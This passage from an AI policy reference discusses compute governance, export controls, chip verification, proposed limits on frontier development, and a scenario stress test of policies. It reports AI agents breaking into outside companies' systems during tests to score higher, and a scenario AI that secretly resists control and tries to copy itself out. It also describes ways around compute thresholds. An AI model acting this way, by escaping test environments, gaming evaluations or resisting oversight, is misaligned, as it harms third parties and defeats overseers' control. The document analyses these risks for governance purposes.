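At half speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold and more than eight years to reach California's, so the American rule applies at a much smaller scale than the safety laws. It also depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on what it is training. A Chinese shopping site could trigger the rule with a large enough customer-service chatbot, while a Californian company training the world's most capable model would not.

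The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. Most American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, though exporters must report the sales. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

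Governments could also license training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would require an authority's approval before training starts.

Location checks show whether chips have stayed where a licence allows. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares inspections, video tours directed by a remote auditor, and a method that times a chip's replies to a trusted server. The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore four milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

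The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would make such checks compulsory for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, and "periodic" audits are one of the options. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that a company expecting an inspection can move its chips beforehand. Even a perfect location check would not show officials what a chip is computing.

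### Verification between states

If rival governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the others were complying. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out much of what the proof would involve. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors for known chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive check. One state records a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves another state's data centre. The operator must later show that the work it declared matches those fingerprints. This would expose undeclared work in that data centre but not in a secret one. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points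 out, a state could run forbidden experiments on a hidden cluster and then carry out the large training run on monitored chips.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of compute governance. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The developer in the earlier example used a cluster of about 10,000 H100s and passed the European threshold in 24 days. Sales records help only partly. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

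They conclude that as dangerous AI needs less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail first. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the chips they would have to find.

### The same instruments, used for another purpose

A foresight team that assumes AI will stay controllable still has good reason to write about compute, because chips are scarce and valuable. The team asks who will have enough of them and will probably recommend investment in data centres, access for start-ups and universities, and export controls against rivals. Canada's public supercomputer is an example of this kind of policy. But the team has no reason to recommend observing or stopping a training run out of concern that the resulting system might not obey.

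| Instrument | Purpose if AI is assumed controllable | Purpose if control may fail |
| - | - | - |
| Reporting of large runs | Planning electricity and chip supply; comparing countries | Learning of a risky run before it ends |
| Thresholds | Sparing small firms from rules; checks against misuse | Triggering tests of whether a model evades correction |
| Licences | Keeping chips from rivals | Refusing or delaying a dangerous run, whoever owns it |
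| Location checks | Catching smugglers | Finding places where an unreported run could happen |
| Verification between states | Enforcing trade and arms deals | Confirming that both sides respect a limit on training |
| Public data centres | Helping firms and researchers compete | Giving safety researchers chips of their own |

A team that assumes AI obeys its users could still want the government to test models that might help someone build a biological weapon. Testing before release would usually be early enough for this purpose, because criminals can't use a model that only its developer can access, unless they steal it. But a model that people can't control may do harm before release, as Anthropic's unreleased research model did when it broke into other organisations' accounts during a test. Officials concerned about control therefore need to know about a model earlier, ideally while the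 developer is still training it.

European law serves the second purpose as well as preventing misuse. So does California's SB 53, which imposes safety duties and also provides for CalCompute, described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) as a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers.

The American remote-access rule serves the first purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions, and adds that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. Nothing in the rule would help officials detect a dangerous run inside the United States.

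The chip measures before Congress have the same emphasis. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that three of them were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The other two are the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The package also aims to keep chipmaking equipment like ASML's from China. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called adding the measures to the defence bill a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

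Bills aimed at dangerous models are at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let the government limit the inputs to frontier AI development, which could include compute.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments could test location checks on chip exports now and use them later to verify a safety agreement. But other policies meant to secure or restrict the supply of chips can make such an agreement harder to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to track chips and also to build their own chip factories, so that a crisis in Taiwan can't cut off supply. Each new factory adds another site that inspectors would have to watch. Export controls may also encourage China to build a supply chain that no foreign inspector can enter.

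### Getting the same ability with less training compute

As algorithms become more efficient, models need less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030 and fall below even the European threshold.

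Officials can lower the compute threshold, but they will then have to supervise more developers, most of them harmless. A high threshold is still useful because new abilities will probably continue to appear first in very large training runs. The leading companies also benefit from better algorithms, and they usually use the efficiency gains to train more capable models. Officials can therefore use a high threshold to learn when an ability first appears, but not when it spreads. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature accepts that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

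Developers can also shift computation from training to use, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari estimates that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then take only 10²⁴. None of the EU, US and British threshold rules that Ansari compares counts computation during use. The American remote-access rule avoids this problem because it measures the capacity of the chips, whatever they are used for. A safety law could do the same, but it would then cover many data centres that only run models for customers.

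Cloud companies could watch for dangerous use. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting such use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

Copying a model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, takes even less computation. Under the European guidelines, the developer of the copy doesn't have to count the computation that trained the original. If the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the copy 2 × 10²⁴, the copy stays well below the threshold despite having much of the original's ability. The Commission could still designate it, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

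Modifying an existing model can take less than 1% of the compute used to train it. The EU treats whoever modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. Someone could therefore remove the safeguards from a downloadable model without taking on a provider's duties.

Developers might also split one training run among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated this with sites too small to be monitored under one proposed agreement. Matching the compute used to train GPT-4 took 101 sites, and matching Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations) took 625. Beyond that, the hardware needed rises sharply because so many sites work together inefficiently. The American rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which is a sensible precaution if officials can find the links.

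All of these methods weaken compute thresholds more than control over chips. They are good reasons to use a threshold only to decide which developers to look at first, and then to test what those developers' models can do.

### Smuggling

American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, took part in efforts to smuggle Nvidia products into China, according to The Business Times. The company denies wrongdoing.

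An export control largely succeeds if it keeps most advanced chips from a rival, but smuggling on a far smaller scale could defeat a rule against dangerous training runs. One per cent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 202,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and someone gathered them in one place, they could reach California's threshold in under 12 days. A government used to tolerating some smuggling under its export controls may not realise that the same system lets too many chips through to enforce a limit on training.

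### Power over the chips

Whoever controls access to advanced chips has great power over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some opponents of export controls fear the controls would concentrate power and enable a single world government. They dismiss the wider case for leaving AI alone as not credible for national security, but the worry about power deserves a better answer, since they themselves expect that a country's strength may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches for chips. A government could use these to stop a dangerous run, or to shut down a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on AI.

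Leaving AI chips unregulated doesn't spread power evenly either, because the richest companies can buy the most. If AI came to do most of the work, these companies could gain much of the influence that workers lost.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between visibility, which is the ability to see who is developing what, and allocation, which is the ability to influence which systems people build. Visibility is much harder to abuse. A government could require developers to report large runs without choosing who receives chips, and could need a court's approval to stop a run. European developers mostly report to officials and submit to tests, though the Commission can also restrict access to a model. American export officials decide which foreign companies and countries may have the chips, so the concern about abuse applies more strongly to them.

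## Limits on building more capable AI

Control over chips would let a government stop a dangerous training run, but officials would still need rules about which runs to stop and for how long. A development limit is a rule that delays, forbids or sets conditions on building more capable AI. People who ask for "a pause" can mean very different rules, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. The last row of the table covers limits on use, which still allow developers to build more capable AI.

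| Limit | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement | End |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Wait between model generations | A developer finishes training a significantly more capable model | A legislature sets the length; a regulator judges which models count | Evaluators inside the company check how staff use the model | After a fixed number of days |
| Approval before training or release | A developer wants to take the next step | A regulator, after tests | Blocking orders and fines | When the regulator approves |
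| Pause tied to a test result | A model fails a test, or its abilities outgrow its safeguards | A regulator, an outside tester or the company | Blocking orders, or only the company's word | When a model passes |
| Ban on a class of system | A system fits the legal definition | A legislature | Penalties and chip monitoring | On repeal, unless the law sets a condition |
| Limit on use in a named area | Someone puts AI to that use | A legislature, a sector's regulator or the supplier | Inspections, liability or contracts | When whoever set the limit lifts it |

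A wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might make loss of control more likely. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's explanation that rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors". If no model could help build its successor until 90 days after its own training, a chain of models that each built the next would produce at most four generations a year. With a 14-day wait, the maximum would be 26.

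If a company must wait before using a new model in its research, the wait sets it back further the more the model would speed up that research. If researchers would work 50% faster with the new model than with the old one, a 90-day wait sets the company back 30 days. If they would work ten times as fast, the same wait sets it back 81 days. A company might avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades, none of them significant by itself, so someone has to track their combined effect.

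Approval can come before a model is trained, before the company's own staff use it, or before the public uses it. The earlier approvals matter more for loss of control, because a misaligned model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

A pause of the third kind has already happened, though the company imposed it on itself in response to an incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. A legal rule would tie both the start and the end of such a pause to tests, so its effectiveness would depend on their quality. A model that behaves well because it recognises a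 test could end the pause too early.

AI suppliers can themselves limit how their models are used. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that act without human control. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and one supplier's limit stops restricting a customer once another supplier agrees to work without it.

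Limits on development mainly address misaligned AI. A rule that keeps AI out of courtrooms would not stop a system from breaking into computers during its own tests. Gradual disempowerment mostly calls for limits on use, because companies and ministries could go on replacing people with existing models even if nobody trained another one. Requiring judges and tax inspectors to be human would slow that process more than a ban on superintelligence, which would leave existing models in use. Slower development also helps somewhat with disempowerment, because it gives societies longer to decide which work to keep for people.

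### The proposals of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July, asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories argue that society may need the option to buy time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter sets no limit and does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

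In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for limits on building more capable AI. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the OpenAI incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

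Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from November, outlines a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine models, with power to block internal training as well as release.
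- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before helping to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up.

The plan combines a wait, approval and a pause tied to tests. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a recommended wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei says it may lengthen this. Safety and security work is exempt, which could cause disputes over what counts as safety research. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models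 until its filters against misuse improve.

Three bills in Congress would go beyond voluntary steps. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with tests for advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), relied on transparency, audits and incident reports and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revision adds no binding federal safety standards but leaves stronger state laws in place.

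Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organisations would do the testing under both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with self-improvement. The federal testing centre could limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight, so it could forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds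 civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). As that title suggests, the main difficulty with any such list is that a definition broad enough to catch superintelligence early may also catch systems that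 people already use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

Few of these proposals state their assumptions about control, so most entries in the third column below are inferred from what each proposal would do.

| Proposal | Main limit | Apparent assumption about control | Status in early December 2026 |
| - | - | - | - |
| Pacing the Frontier | None yet | Oversight may need more time | Open letter |
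| Amodei's plan | Wait, approval and thresholds | Careful developers can keep control if they have time | Essay; partly voluntary practice at Anthropic |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Power to block dangerous models | Outside checks can reveal the danger | Bill |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | A regulator can recognise a dangerous model before the public gets it | Bill |
| SAFE AI | Tests before internal use; bounds on capability growth | Models may escape control inside the company | Discussion draft |
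| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban | No test result would make superintelligence acceptable | Bill |

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, so none is law. The states have moved faster, but their laws don't limit what developers can build. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

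If a foresight team assumes that AI obeys its users, the risk of misuse is still a reason to require approval before release. Requiring developers to wait between generations of models is much harder to defend, because a controllable model that quickly builds a better controllable model would be mostly beneficial.

### Growth against extinction

Before writing about safety spending, Jones asked when a society should stop using AI altogether. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), each year of advanced AI makes people richer but carries a small chance of extinction. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, after which it stops. If consumption per person, *c*, grows at rate *g* and the yearly risk is δ, expected well-being is

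e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*).

The first factor is the chance of surviving *T* years, and *u*(*c*) is the well-being that people get from the consumption they have reached by then. One more year is worthwhile until

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets its current value at 6. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra goods. The right side is the growth society gets per unit of risk.

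With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10. Society therefore starts using AI, and stops once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. A higher γ also means more aversion to risk.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
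| - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Societies with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but those with a γ of 2 stop before they are twice as rich. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, and none of these societies would take the risk at all.

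The acceptable level of risk changes again if AI saves lives. Jones finds that people who are cautious about gambling for wealth may accept much larger risks for longer lives. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but there is no similar reason for a second extra decade to be worth much less than the first. In the simplest case, where AI would either kill everyone at once or double everyone's remaining years, someone who cared only about the expected years of people now alive would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who also counted future generations would accept far less.

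A study that assumes AI stays controllable and ignores catastrophic misuse sets δ to zero. The ratio *g* ÷ δ then has no upper limit, so society never has a reason to stop. Delay only makes people poorer, whatever their attitude to risk, because it does not reduce risk. If growth of 10% a year starts 90 days late, people are about 2.4% poorer at every later date than they would have been.

If AI carries any risk, a delay is worthwhile only if AI becomes safer in the meantime, because otherwise people would face the same risk later. Suppose safety research during a delay halves the yearly risk to 0.5%. In the model, people with a γ of 2 would then use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and end up three times as rich as today. They would also accept a slightly higher total risk, about 5%. Anyone who wants AI's benefits could therefore support a delay that made AI safer.

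### Lives lost to delay

Amodei has a personal reason to dislike delay, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying that progress by 90 days would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths.

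That is a serious objection to a pause, but it can be weighed against the risk of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether a 90-day delay would lower it that much. Delaying only the use of new models in AI research would also hold back medicine less than pausing all development, because doctors and biologists could use those models in the meantime.

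The value of extra time depends on what researchers can do with it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that now need study. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a judgement by someone who runs an AI company, and the same reasoning could justify delaying a pause until models are more informative still.

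He nevertheless rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic no longer believed this last point, he writes, it would stop. Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause in June, when, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), it called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down. The two positions are compatible if he thinks such an agreement can't be reached.

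### Who gains from a limit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can more easily afford costly tests, and a regulator that relies on the leading companies' experts may come to share their views.

People who want stricter rules have a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft law Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about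 8% in early trading on the news of the November plan. This suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The charge fits some limits better than others. A licence that takes years and millions of dollars to obtain would protect the companies that already have one. But a wait between model generations, at least at first, holds back whoever has the best model while others catch up. Amodei's plan exempts companies far from the frontier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him insisting that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to regulate further in most areas.

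A more direct way to address regulatory capture is to have someone other than the companies write the standards. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, ask Congress to give the government that power and to require independent audits. Companies could still lobby the regulator, but they would have to persuade it rather than write the standards themselves.

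### Rivals who do not stop

Each AI company may prefer that all of them slow down, yet fear being the only one to do so. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sees "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubts that even Elon Musk would agree to one. Musk and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes, but their approval doesn't commit them to slowing down. Anthropic gave up more with its six-week delay, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

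A law can solve this problem within one country by binding every company at once. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination are legally difficult for companies to arrange themselves and need government support.

Limits are harder to apply in China, because no American law applies to its developers. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose a 90-day wait sets American companies back 30 days per generation, as in the earlier example, and they produce three generations a year. They would lose three months a year, so the lead would last two to four years if Chinese companies kept their pace.

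American companies might not keep their lead over China if the US limits them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. It would do so only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips to protect the lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, but criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence while asking for limits.

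In September 2026, the US and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In any case, it concerns how AI is used, not whether more capable AI is built.

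Rival governments have not agreed to slow or limit AI development. A mandatory wait between generations of models would be a difficult first agreement, because satellites and chip counts cannot show whether engineers are using one model to design the next. To check compliance, each side would have to let the other's evaluators into its companies. A cap on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but it would do less to slow a company that improves its models through better algorithms.

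## Which policies hold up whether or not AI stays controllable

A government can choose AI policies without first deciding how likely people are to lose control of AI. Officials can look for measures that help both in scenarios where people keep control and in scenarios where they lose it. Britain has published a set of scenarios they can use for this.

### The British scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, varies six critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who develops and can use the best models, security, adoption, worker displacement, and international cooperation. Security includes whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended". Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on all six. The table gives three of them.

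| Scenario | Capability | Security | Displacement of workers | The world in 2030 |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | AI progress slows; firms use AI widely but give it little authority |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | Downloadable models nearly match the best; attacks and rogue systems do serious harm |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 | AI can do most remote work, people stay involved, and the economy booms |
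| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 | AI can do most remote work, firms replace staff, and profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists control |

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030. AI that scores 1 on capability is still much more capable than the AI of June 2026, and there is still some crime at a security score of 5.

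The security score combines four things: whether AI follows its operators' intentions, whether people can control it, whether they can understand its reasoning, and how much harm criminals and hostile states do with it. Hackers alone could therefore produce a low score. In Open Frontier, attackers usually beat defenders, and operators also occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

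The office left out anything the British government might do, so that departments could add their own policies and compare the results. It also gave no likelihoods.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029. Unknown to its developers, the leading American system acquired the goals of resisting control and gaining influence during training. Its misbehaviour looks like a few isolated incidents, repairs seem to work, and nobody can check its reasoning. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But the United States is racing China, so the people in charge dismiss the warnings and let the system run critical services. People still sign off the biggest decisions, though they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The main story stops in 2030, before any catastrophe, but the office thinks the system could later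 do severe harm to keep or extend its power.

The Government Office for Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) also varied safety, with scores of 1, 5, 2, 4 and 4 across its five scenarios. Yet its three "low regret" areas were reducing bias, spreading AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. It did say that officials would need new ways to evaluate very capable systems, and it treated the pace of development as a trade-off between getting benefits sooner and giving regulators time to catch up. Varying control therefore doesn't guarantee that safety measures end up on a no-regret list, because some that are valuable in one future have drawbacks in another.

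### A stress test of seven policies

The next table scores seven policies against the five British scenarios. The scores are this reference's judgement, not the office's. A 2 means the policy helps a great deal, a 1 means it helps somewhat, and a 0 means it makes little difference or its drawbacks roughly cancel its benefits. Negative scores mean it does harm.

The test assumes every policy is in force from 2027. Safety research includes independent testing of models. The development limit blocks a more capable model until its developer shows that people can oversee and stop it. Compute monitoring and the development limit also apply to American developers, because British rules alone would not cover the system in the Take-Off scenario. This assumption is generous, since the American government there is in a hurry.

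| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Faster adoption | 2: firms underuse AI that mostly behaves | 0: higher productivity, but more for attackers and rogue systems to disrupt | 1: helps slower firms catch up, though chips and power are short | −1: adds to mass layoffs | −2: gives a deceptive system more control |
| Reskilling | 1: few people lose their jobs, but many of them take pay cuts | 1: displaced workers find jobs, often at lower pay | 2: many new jobs in running and checking AI | 1: manual and face-to-face jobs grow, but only half of the displaced find work | 1: some manual and face-to-face jobs remain |
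| Income support | 1: cushions a few layoffs | 1: cushions more layoffs, though most people find new work | 0: unemployment is stable and pay rises | 2: unemployment reaches recession levels and spending falls | 2: unemployment is higher still |
| Safety research | 1: fewer deleted files and hijacked agents | 2: rogue systems cause outages while research is short of money | 1: could bring safety gains before the accidents | 1: AI mostly obeys, but may soon automate AI research | 2: could expose the system's hidden aims |
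| Manual fallback in infrastructure | 0: agents have little authority, so extra staff bring little benefit | 2: attacks and rogue systems interrupt services | 1: many workers struggle when AI fails | 1: AI in payments and infrastructure makes cyberattacks more damaging | 2: people could run critical services without the system |
| Compute monitoring | 0: little to detect | 1: could help locate rogue systems, but small models need few chips | 2: countries struggle to verify shared standards | 1: could give warning of automated AI research | 1: helps rivals check each other, but officials already know about the leading system |
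| Conditional development limit | −1: adds testing costs when there is little to stop | 1: stops some unsafe releases, but not Chinese ones | 0: prevents some accidents but delays useful models | 0: most models pass after a delay | 2: nobody can verify the system's reasoning, so it fails |

Reskilling and safety research are the only policies that help in all five scenarios. The value of faster adoption varies the most, from very useful in Slow Burn to dangerous in Take-Off. A government could narrow that range by promoting AI mainly for uses where a failure would do little damage.

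The development limit is a poor candidate for a no-regret list but a good contingency plan. Officials could write the law and prepare the tests now, then bring the limit into force if they see signs that AI is advancing faster than in Slow Burn.

### Deleting the two low-security scenarios

A foresight team that assumed AI would be secure would leave out Open Frontier and Take-Off, which changes the average scores as follows.

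| Policy | Average over all five | Average over the remaining three |
| - | - | - |
| Safety research | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Reskilling | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Income support | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Manual fallback in infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Compute monitoring | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conditional development limit | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Reskilling overtakes safety research, and faster adoption rises from last place to tie with manual fallback. The development limit goes from slightly useful to slightly harmful. Compute monitoring's average stays the same because the countries in Augmented Growth have agreed on safety standards and need to know whether the others are following them.

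If a foresight team leaves out scenarios where people lose control of AI, reskilling and safety research still help in every remaining scenario, so a strict list of no-regret policies would stay the same. But the team would have little reason to fund research into hidden aims in AI systems.

These rankings are fragile. Raising manual fallback's score by one point in a single scenario would add 0.2 to its five-scenario average and tie it with safety research. Someone who thought power companies needed backup staff even in Slow Burn would make that change.

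Deleting Take-Off removes more than loss of control. The scenario also has the most capable AI and the highest unemployment, which is why the case for income support weakens without it. A comparison that isolated the effect of control would keep Take-Off but make its AI controllable. Because the layoffs would remain, income support would stay at 2 and faster adoption would rise from −2 to perhaps −1. Manual fallback would fall from 2 to 1 and the development limit from 2 to 0. The British set has no such scenario. The 2023 set included one with top capability and a safety score of 4, but the office merged it with a less safe one to make Take-Off.

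A simple average also treats all the scenarios as equally likely. If *P* stands for the probability of a scenario, the expected score of the development limit is

*P*(Open Frontier) + 2 × *P*(Take-Off) − *P*(Slow Burn).

Suppose Open Frontier has a 10% chance, Take-Off 15% and Slow Burn 30%. The result is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the limit is worth having. If Take-Off has a 5% chance instead, the result is −0.1 and the limit is not worth having. People who agree on every score in the table can therefore still disagree about the limit if they assign the scenarios different probabilities.

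But the scale understates the stakes in Take-Off. Income support and the development limit both score 2 there, although income support helps people through unemployment and the limit might prevent a catastrophe. A planner who gave the limit a 10 in Take-Off would favour it even if that scenario had only a 5% chance of happening.

### What the three secure scenarios still contain

Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy all have high security scores, but none of them shows people keeping control without effort.

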